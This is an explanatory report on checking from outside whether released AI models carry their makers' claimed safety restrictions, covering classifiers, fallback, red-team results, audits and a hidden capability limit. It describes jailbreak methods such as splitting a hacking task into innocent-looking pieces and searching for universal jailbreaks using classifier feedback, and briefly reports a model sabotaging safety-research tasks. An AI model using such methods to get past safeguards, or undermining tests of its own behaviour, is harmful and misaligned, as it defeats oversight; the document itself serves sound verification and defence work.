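# Checking from outside whether released AI models carry the safety restrictions their makers claim

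## What a restricted version is, and what there is to check

A large language model is a program that answers written requests with text, computer code or commands to other software. Its behaviour comes from its parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the parameters of their strongest models on servers that they or their cloud partners control. A customer sends a request over the internet and gets an answer, but cannot see what happens in between.

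Some of these models can now find and exploit software flaws or help design viruses. People who defend computers or develop gene therapies want those same skills, so companies sell one model in several versions. The public gets a guardrailed version, which has safeguards that another version of the same model lacks. A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits harmful use, whether the developer trains it into the model or places it around the model. Customers who pass a company's vetting can get some safeguards lifted through a trusted access programme. Anthropic sells one model this way under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it launched in June 2026.

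Most of what the public knows about these safeguards comes from the model's developer, mainly through the system card, a report the developer writes on the model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. How well outsiders can check the developer's claims depends first on where the restriction is applied.

### One request, five places to stop it

A user might upload a compiled program, which exists only as machine code without the readable source, and ask the model to find a flaw that would let an intruder in. The user could be a security firm with a product to protect, or a thief. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the pair that followed in September, says the public version may search source code for flaws but not compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to be working without the source.

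The account check comes first. Each account belongs to an access tier, which depends on who the user is and has its own set of safeguards. Ordinary subscribers get the full set. A laboratory in Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gets Mythos 5.1 with the biology safeguards relaxed, but this doesn't help it work with a compiled program. Anthropic planned to offer similar access for security work "in the near future" and meanwhile pointed users to a different model, Claude Opus 5.

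For an ordinary account, classifiers run alongside the model as it starts to process the text. A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags those in a restricted area. Anthropic's cyber classifiers work in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model trained for this task then examines the flagged traffic. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the traffic.

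On most interfaces, a blocked request to Fable 5.1 triggers fallback, in which the service passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer instead. The user with the compiled program may therefore still get an answer, but from a model less skilled at the task. Anthropic promised at the June launch that users would see a notice whenever fallback occurred.

Classifiers miss some harmful content, and some users try to get past them with jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that get a model to give what its safeguards should block. If a jailbreak gets past the classifiers, only the model's own training remains to stop it. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and that tendency is stored in the model's parameters, but it doesn't always work. With the classifiers off and no standing instructions, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful requests in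 Anthropic's single-question test, which covers 16 subject areas in seven languages. The grading is deliberately strict, though, and many of the failed answers discouraged the user while still giving procedural detail.

The last measure is monitoring after the fact. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days so that it can look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests. Monitoring can't stop an answer that has already been sent, but it lets the company find out what went wrong and retrain the classifiers against it.

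Companies divide the layers up differently. An October 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page lists four: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough monitoring classifiers, and jailbreak detection with a rapid response. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes four, including the model's trained behaviour and the sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the model can reach. Both companies use several layers so that if one fails, another may catch the problem. But a refusal can look the same whichever layer produced it. If a company weakened one layer, on purpose or by accident, an outside tester would see no change as long as another layer still caught the test requests.

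### The model and the deployment

A model's parameters are distinct from its deployment, which is the model plus everything around it: classifiers, fallback rules, account tiers, monitoring, and the system prompt (standing instructions that the company puts in front of every conversation). People say "the model is safe" about both, and it can easily be true of only one.

Anthropic's own figures show how far they can part. The 94.67% is the result for Fable 5.1 through the API, the interface that programmers use, with no system prompt. On claude.ai, the consumer website, the same parameters with a system prompt scored 99.53%. The share of harmful responses fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, about an elevenfold drop, and a page of instructions did it. (Neither figure includes the classifiers, which run in the real service.)

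In cybersecurity the gap is wider. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts against known flaws in the Firefox 147 browser, tested without the browser's outer defences. Fable 5.1, the public version, has identical parameters, but its classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's cyber tests, so it performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The claim that Fable 5.1 is "no more capable at hacking than Opus 4.8" is therefore about right for the deployed system as long as the classifiers keep working, but false of the parameters.

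*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, points out that parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model may refuse a harmful request in one chat but help with it when someone spreads the work over several chats, or builds the model into software that chains many steps together. Something similar happened when the testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits out of Fable 5.1. In ten sessions, its testers split the task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and Anthropic's policy allowed every piece. Six sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could get comparable results without Fable's help. That may well be right, but Anthropic presents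 it as an expectation rather than a measured result.

Brundage and colleagues describe two more ways a true finding can mislead. The first, which they call configuration drift, happens when a company changes a system without changing the model's parameters, for example by loosening a filter, connecting a new tool, or changing which users are routed to which model. Last month's test results then describe a system that no longer exists. The second, which they call portfolio blindness, arises because a company runs many variants at once, including research models, previews for partners and versions adapted to single customers, and the public one is usually the best-behaved.

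In the extreme case, someone steals the parameters and gets the model without the classifiers, the fallback, the account checks or the monitoring. The only restrictions left are the model's learned refusals, and further training can remove those. The same is true of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

### What an outsider can ask

Checking a restriction means answering five questions: whether it exists, whether the company is serving the version it describes, whether the restriction covers every product and cloud service through which people reach the model, how hard it is to defeat, and who is exempt from it. A company can answer any one of these truthfully and leave the other four open.

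Whether a restriction exists is the easiest thing to test. Anyone with an account can ask for something the company claims to block and see how the model responds. A clear failure to block the request is enough to disprove the company's claim.

It is hard to tell whether a published result applies to the live service. Anthropic ran its claude.ai tests with a "near-final" version of the system prompt, so the 99.53% figure comes from a slightly different configuration than the one users got. The difference is probably trivial, but an outsider cannot confirm that, and the company can change the prompt again at any time.

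Careful wording matters most in describing where the restrictions apply. Fable 5.1 falls back to the weaker model on "most" interfaces, so on some it does something else. Only vetted users can access Mythos 5.1 directly, but every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, which runs on it. Claude Security scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review, which is much narrower than open access to the model. Still, a reader told only that Mythos 5.1 is limited to vetted users would misunderstand where it runs.

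Some safeguards are harder to defeat than others. Anthropic rates a jailbreak on four scales: how much it adds to what the attacker could already do, how many different tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The most feared kind is the universal jailbreak, one method that works across a whole class of blocked requests. The usual test is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, also a testing company, got useful information on 2 of 200 questions. Anthropic published these results in its own report, and a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a longer one would also fail. Anthropic calls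 jailbreaking its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

The list of exempt users matters because vetting replaces the safeguards that the company has lifted for them. Anthropic's 2024 plan gives two criteria: how trustworthy the partner is and how beneficial its purpose is. Outsiders cannot see how strictly the company applies these published criteria, or to whom.

### Three kinds of access

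What an assessor can find out depends on the access the company gives. With black-box access, the assessor can only send requests and read answers. Access to internal workings may also let the assessor see the model's activations or parameters, retrain it, or switch safeguards off one at a time. Specialists call this gray-box access when it is partial and white-box access when it is full. Access to documents and staff covers release checklists, incident reports, records of who approved what, and interviews with the people involved. An assessor can have more than one kind of access, and an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company, could in principle have all three.

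| Question | Requests and answers only | Internal workings | Documents and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the restriction exist? | Yes, for the subjects tested | Yes, and which layer does the work | Only what the company intended |
| Is this the version being served? | Weakly, by comparing answers | Yes, if the assessor can tie the inspected copy to the live service | Release records, taken on trust |
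| Does it cover every product and cloud service? | One product at a time | Only for systems the company opens | The full list of deployments, if the list is honest |
| How hard is it to defeat? | A success proves a weakness, a failure proves little | Stronger attacks on each layer, still no proof | Past incidents and unpublished tests |
| Who is exempt? | Almost nothing | Account rules, if the company shows its settings | Customer lists and vetting decisions |

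"Black-box" access varies in practice. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels. They want the auditor to have several versions of the model and a switch for the safety classifiers even at the lowest level, where assessors work through an API for a few weeks or months. With the switch, an auditor can distinguish the model's learned refusals from a classifier's blocks, whereas an ordinary customer can only guess which is which. But an auditor at this level takes the company's statements largely at face value and would miss deliberate concealment.

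The next level takes months and adds partial access to internals, internal records and interviews. An auditor would build a statistical signature of the model under inspection and compare it with that of the model customers reach, to check what the company is serving. Brundage and colleagues put the cost at a million dollars or more, against $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level, but stress that these figures are uncertain. A company that set out to deceive could still get past such an audit. The highest level is meant to catch a hidden copy running with its safeguards removed. It uses unannounced inspections and attestation, a signed statement from a chip about which software is running on it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that level infeasible for the time being.

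Access also helps answer only the questions that evaluators choose to study. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, examined Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR had ten working days of API access with the model's reasoning visible, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. This is much more than any customer gets. But METR was studying how well the model could do AI research, and it states in Anthropic's report that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold. The work does not help answer any of the five questions about the public version's restrictions.

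### What safety levels measure

Developers also assign safety levels to their models. These levels grade how dangerous a model's abilities are, or how much protection those abilities require. Unlike a car's crash-test rating, they don't measure how safe the model is.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are of the second sort. In the 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, ASL-2 and ASL-3 are standards of protection. A model whose abilities are well short of the company's danger thresholds needs only ASL-2. Anthropic may release a model that passes a threshold only with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards in place. A higher number therefore means both more danger and more protection, and it doesn't show how the two balance out. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

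Anthropic's current grades for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, describe a model's ability. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon of a known kind with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as CB-1, as a precaution and without claiming certainty, and judges that it falls short of CB-2. Fable 5.1 has the same parameters, so it has the same grade. The grade therefore does not distinguish the two products, which differ only in how they handle dangerous requests. Nor does it determine the amount of protection, because Anthropic put extra limits on biology research in the public version even though the model had not reached CB-2.

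OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

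On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, and set out stronger safeguards for its release. The designation changed because OpenAI had learned more about what Astra could do. It doesn't show how well the safeguards work, which requires separate evidence. The definitions may also change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the framework was under revision.

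Both schemes cover only the most severe harms. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could stay below every threshold and still give a teenager instructions for self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, persuasion is outside the framework. The company handles it through its rules for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse.

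## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model sold in two versions

In April 2026, two months before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. The model was far better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws on its own. Anthropic gave it only to organisations that defend important software, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Jacobs, in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*, reports that about 150 organisations took part and found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* puts the number of organisations at about 200. Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer the same abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough.

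On 9 June Anthropic announced Fable 5, which went to the public, and Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing partners as an upgrade to the preview. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), less than half the price of the preview. Mythos customers therefore pay nothing extra to have safeguards lifted, but they need Anthropic's approval.

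### What each version blocks

The classifiers on Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (copying a model by training another one on its answers), and work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic at first applied the last of these restrictions without telling users, as the next section describes.

What happens to a flagged request depends on the interface. According to Anthropic's system card for the two models, the web, desktop and phone apps automatically switch to Opus 4.8 and show the user which model answered. The API blocks the request by default and returns the category of the refusal, but programmers can opt to have Opus 4.8 answer instead. Some other Claude products also switch automatically, don't let users turn this off, and record the switch as an event in the session.

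The new block is widest in biology. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. One reason was a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use for delivery. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not trained it for this, yet it outperformed models built specifically for proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so for now Anthropic sends most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each new system card, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of biology questions that trigger fallback is sometimes "comically" broad.

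Mythos 5 removes only some of these safeguards. Glasswing partners get the model without the cyber safeguards. At launch, Anthropic also planned a tier for a small number of life scientists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. The name "Mythos 5" therefore covers at least two access tiers, and you can't tell which safeguards have been removed for someone just from knowing that they have access to it.

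### How the classifiers draw the line

Fable 5 has the same two-stage screen as Fable 5.1, a probe followed by a language model. To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then used automated attackers to generate new attacks and added those to the training data. It gave extra weight to tasks in which the model uses software tools over many steps, because it thinks widespread abuse depends on such tasks.

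The classifiers can take a while to react. ExploitBench is a public test in which a model tries to build exploits for flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. The Fable 5 classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. Testers at 10a Labs similarly noticed that the classifiers detected the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces of it had appeared together. That makes it harder to hide an attack by avoiding suspicious words, but the model may have done some of the work before the block arrives.

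Anthropic blocks some cybersecurity requests that it knows are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the safety margin. Anthropic sets the cut-off for blocking well below the level of risk it considers dangerous, so someone with a weak jailbreak may get past the cut-off and still reach only the margin, where the answers are of little use to an attacker. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that users would find the extra refusals frustrating.

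In July Anthropic published a detailed list of what the cyber classifiers should and should not stop:

| Category | Examples | What the Fable 5 classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins to test security), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts |
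| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" as a margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Outsiders can use the list to determine in advance what would count as a failure. If Fable 5 writes working ransomware, the safeguard has failed by Anthropic's standard. The low-risk category is much harder to test, because both a block and an answer fit Anthropic's description. An outsider who gets an answer there may have found a jailbreak, or may have sent one of the many requests that Anthropic lets through. This ambiguity mattered in the June dispute over a reported bypass (covered in a later section).

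### What a customer could check

Customers could easily confirm that the blocks existed. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article about outside attempts to measure the model, reports that the model refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. This is good independent evidence for Anthropic's claim that the blocks have broad coverage.

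The fallback notices were harder to use than Anthropic's promise suggests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, not in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done which task. Someone who read only the answers could have credited Fable 5 with work done by Opus 4.8, the weaker model.

Anthropic's most quoted figure is that fallback happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. It published this on launch day, so the "early data" behind it is unlikely to reflect ordinary public use. An average over all sessions is also a poor guide to how often any one user will see fallback. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, saw fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks, the share was about 35%.

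None of this contradicts Anthropic, since such tests presumably contain much more science than everyday traffic does. Vals AI published its scores in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Customers can measure the refusal rate for their own work, but only Anthropic can calculate it for all traffic.

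Customers could also repeat part of Anthropic's main cybersecurity test. Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests, because otherwise Opus 4.8 would have answered them and added to the score. In this mode Fable 5 made no progress on any of the tasks. The API also blocks flagged requests by default, so a customer could run a similar check with a public test such as ExploitBench.

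But the result shows less than it seems to. Nobody in this test tried to evade the safeguards, so it measures whether the classifiers recognise an undisguised attack. And real users who trigger fallback still get whatever help Opus 4.8 is willing to give. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 built a working exploit in 8.8% of attempts, against 88.4% for Mythos 5. That is a large reduction, but it isn't zero. (Opus 4.8 does have cyber safeguards of its own.)

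### What only invited testers could check

Before the launch, outsiders could attack the new safeguards only in tests that Anthropic had set up. Anthropic's main claim from those tests was that an outside bug bounty, which pays people for successful jailbreaks, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.

The details in the system card make this much weaker. Gray Swan and Anthropic ran a public and a private competition. The public one drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours, but participants were attacking Opus 4.8, fitted with safeguards similar to Fable's. These used the same classifier and a different probe, which was trained on the same data but read the activations of Opus 4.8. Participants found no universal jailbreak and two that worked on single tasks. In the private competition, people attacked Fable 5 itself before its release.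 They made 2,000 submissions, about one for every 50 attempts in the public competition, and none succeeded.

The stand-in was a reasonable choice because the classifier is half of the system, and a method that beat it on Opus 4.8 would have been a serious warning about Fable 5. Failure to beat it is less informative, because nobody knows how well the result carries over to a different probe on a more capable model. Anthropic admits this limit and several others. Unlike real attackers, participants could not rewind a conversation after a block, and they could not run highly automated attacks because they had no API access.

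In Anthropic's internal test, an automated attacker built on a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals gets up to 400 turns to make the target model complete a short hacking task. It can break the task into pieces and rewind whenever it hits a block. It succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. This is the best evidence that the new safeguards are stronger than the old ones, because the same attacker faced all three models. Many of the tasks were simple, though, such as encrypting files on a remote server.

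The most worrying result came from Trajectory Labs, which got Opus 4.8, again with Fable-like safeguards, to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The firm had developed its method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also spent about five days on a known technique for building universal jailbreaks but didn't find one. The UK AISI, whose tests a later section describes, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak by launch.

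These results fit Anthropic's own expectation that its safeguards will hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", which is less than the launch post might lead a reader to assume. Anthropic plans to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can spot them and respond before anyone uses them at scale. How well that works depends on its monitoring, which the bug bounty didn't test.

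In its statement on the June suspension of the two models, Anthropic gives a larger total, "thousands of hours" of red-teaming by governments, private firms and its own staff. It also cites users' complaints about excessive blocking as a sign that the safeguards are strong. This is a poor argument, because the complaints show only that the classifiers block many ordinary requests, and such classifiers can still be easy to fool. Since July, outside researchers have been able to submit possible jailbreaks of the public model through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. This opens testing to people Anthropic didn't choose, although Anthropic still reviews their submissions.

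### What rests on Anthropic's word

Customers have to take on trust the claim that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Ordinary customers can't use Mythos 5. A Glasswing partner with access to both could compare their answers to harmless questions, but similar answers would not prove that the parameters are identical.

The promises about data are no easier to check. Anthropic promises not to train new models on the retained data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days "in almost all cases". The 30-day retention rule applies even to traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services. Paying users of earlier models such as Opus and Sonnet could opt out of retention, which iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* describes as a requirement in regulated industries.

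The retention rule also left the public without an independent test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the foundation's secret questions.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula, examines how much of the card outsiders could verify. It compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but does not test the models. It reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or its own evaluation methods, and others need very large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer. The finding is about ability scores, but the safeguard tests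 have the same problem. For example, an outsider can't repeat the automated attack on Fable 5 without the specially prepared version of Opus 4.7 that carried it out.

Simula also criticises Anthropic for reporting declines in safety under reassuring headlines in the card. Simula's examples include a UK AISI finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its own behaviour. The researchers also say the model handles conversations about self-harm less well.

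The criticism is only partly fair. Anthropic mentions the self-harm problem in the card's opening summary and says system prompt changes largely dealt with it. The summary leaves out the sevenfold increase and describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. Both examples are reasons to read past the summary when a claim rests on the company's word, as the bug bounty figures do, though neither shows how well the classifiers work.

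The Simula researchers found similar limits in the OpenAI and Google cards. They credit Anthropic with giving more information than either company on how its models compare with competitors' and on whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

### What has changed since the launch

The safeguards have changed since outsiders examined them in June. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after the suspension, it had an additional classifier aimed at the reported bypass. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The launch figure of under 5% predates that change.

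Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which is weaker than Mythos 5 at building exploits. Anthropic says its safeguards match Fable 5's, except that every user may search source code for flaws, though still not compiled programs. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions than on Fable 5. Source-code searches may have made up a very large share of the blocked traffic, or Anthropic may have narrowed the safety margin, since SecurityWeek describes the classifiers as tuned to be less restrictive. Either way, a one-line change in the published rules accompanied a large change in what users could do, so the rules alone are a poor guide to how strict a safeguard is in practice.

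Anthropic applied the same rule on source code to Fable 5.1 in September and kept Fable 5's biology safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the release partly as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. According to the system card, the new classifiers block far less defensive coding than Fable 5's did at launch, though still more than Opus 5's. Anthropic measured this on samples of its customers' traffic, using a language model to decide which sessions were purely defensive, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Fable 5.1 resisted a revised version of the automated attack about as well as Fable 5. If these results are right, Anthropic reduced false alarms without making the safeguards easier to break.

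Fable 5.1 still sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8, although Opus 5 is newer and Anthropic wrote in June that these requests would go to the most recent Opus model. This is probably because Opus 5 is too good at hacking to be a safe fallback. With safeguards off, it built working exploits in 131 of 250 attempts in the Firefox test.

Anthropic has also widened access to Mythos. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it opened Mythos 5 to Enterprise customers through its code scanner, Claude Security, and said it was working with security companies to build the model into their products. The latest versions are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026 according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a software directory entry. The entry lists three ways to get access to Mythos 5.2: the Cyber Verification Program for security work,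 the Life Sciences Verification Program for biomedical research, and Claude Security for Enterprise customers. An organisation that wants the model for general software or office work cannot apply and has to use Fable or Opus.

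## The hidden limit in Fable 5, and tests of which model a service provides

Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 named only three of the four restricted subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The fourth, building frontier AI models, appeared on page 13 of the 319-page system card. If someone asked for help with it, the service would give a worse answer, without the fallback or notice that applied to the other subjects.

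### What the card disclosed

Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the launch, quotes the original in full. The limit applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (an LLM is a large language model). Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for spreading a training run over many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic didn't want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, and its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models.

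The card listed three methods Anthropic might use. Prompt modification changes the user's request, or adds instructions to it, before it reaches the model. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the company adds to the model's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of parameters, which the company can switch in when needed, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. With any of these methods, the answer still comes from Fable 5 and can look like the best answer the model can give. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

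In the revised card, Anthropic adds that early prototypes of the limit made the model repeatedly fail at reasoning, which the company treated as a sign of possible distress. The launched version did not raise Anthropic's measures of distress. The most obvious symptom an outsider might have spotted was therefore probably gone before the model's public release.

Press accounts disagree about what the limit covered. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that it targeted distillation. That cannot be right, because the original passage lists distillation among the subjects with visible safeguards and contrasts those safeguards with the hidden limit. The revised card also lists the two restrictions separately. They are easy to confuse because both are aimed at people building competing models.

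Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) made a different mistake in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, writing that flagged requests went to a less capable model. According to the original passage, Fable 5 would not fall back to another model, so a tester looking for a second model behind the service would have been looking for the wrong thing.

### How people found out

People learned of the limit by reading a passage that described it. On 10 June, Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, quoted the passage and credited Jonathon Ready with pointing it out. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, also traces the backlash to that one paragraph.

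No published test seems to have caught the limit. Some articles report that researchers noticed the weaker answers themselves, but include no prompt, output or measurement as evidence. Testers had very little time, because Anthropic announced its reversal late on Wednesday 10 June, a day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Nobody knows whether a longer search would have found the limit.

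One user's experience after the change suggests that the hidden limit would have been hard to notice. In a comment on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the user described asking Fable 5 to check the mathematics in a machine-learning paper and getting a notice that Opus 4.8 had taken over. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the user would not have known about the switch without the notice. A small change to the same model is presumably even easier to miss than a switch to a different one.

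### The objections and Anthropic's defence

Many of the objections were about power. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would widen its lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies. Goldman quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist and thinks concentrating these abilities slows science.

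Other objections were about trust. Users can report a mistaken block only if they know about it, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says such reports made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise. With a hidden limit, Anthropic would lose that feedback and could widen the restriction without anyone noticing. According to the essay, safety researchers said they were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all because they couldn't tell whether their projects would trigger the limit. Understanding AI reports a related worry that a researcher might publish a low score on an academic benchmark without knowing that Anthropic had caused it.

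In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false alarms. Anthropic now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

Hiding the limit does make probing harder. Many automated jailbreaks work by trying thousands of variations and keeping the ones that get further. The UK AISI has published a method of this kind that finds universal jailbreaks by checking whether a classifier flags each attempt. Attackers can get that information from a block notice, but a slightly worse answer is much harder to learn from.

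Hiding which requests trigger a restriction from attackers also hides it from honest testers, who need that information to find out where the restriction begins and whether it is broader than the company claims. The essay also asks why, if silence is so effective, Anthropic didn't use it for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the stakes are higher. Anthropic's statement suggests that it used silence to make up for a classifier that wasn't ready.

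Anthropic kept the restriction and made it visible, handling flagged requests the same way as those on cybersecurity or biology. The company warned that users might see more false alarms. It also gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a national-security reason for keeping the limit, saying it doesn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

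Outsiders can count visible blocks, but they could not have counted how often the hidden limit took effect. Kilo, a company that makes coding tools, ran 445 coding sessions with Fable 5 on launch day and found that 88 included at least one refusal or switch to Opus.

### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Companies have other reasons to change what they serve without saying so. A provider might send some requests to a smaller model to save money, or to a different model when the usual one is busy. Earlier in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic had made its Claude Code tool worse through unannounced changes. In each case, the customer wants to know whether the model answering is the one the company advertises.

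Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a standard problem in statistics. A language model picks its words partly at random, so two answers from the same model usually differ. The tester therefore has to compare many answers from the service with many from a copy known to be genuine, and ask whether both sets could have come from the same source. This is called a two-sample test. It works as follows:

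1. Choose a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 random snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages and asked the model to continue each one, for up to 50 tokens.
2. Run the genuine model and collect an average of ten answers per prompt. This is the reference sample.
3. Send the same prompts to the service, with the same settings, and collect the same number of answers.
4. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. This similarity score is called a Hamming kernel.
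5. Work out how similar the answers are within each sample and between the two samples, and combine the results into one number, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
6. Find out how large an MMD chance alone would produce. One way is to mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two groups and recalculate, perhaps 1,000 times. If at most 5% of these shuffled values are as large as the real one, conclude that the service differs from the reference.

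The formula in the fifth step is:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 × E[k(y, z)]

P is the reference and Q is the service. The answers y and y′ come from P, z and z′ come from Q, k is the similarity score, and E is the average over many pairs. If the two sources are the same, answers from different samples are on average as similar as answers from the same sample, so the three terms cancel out.

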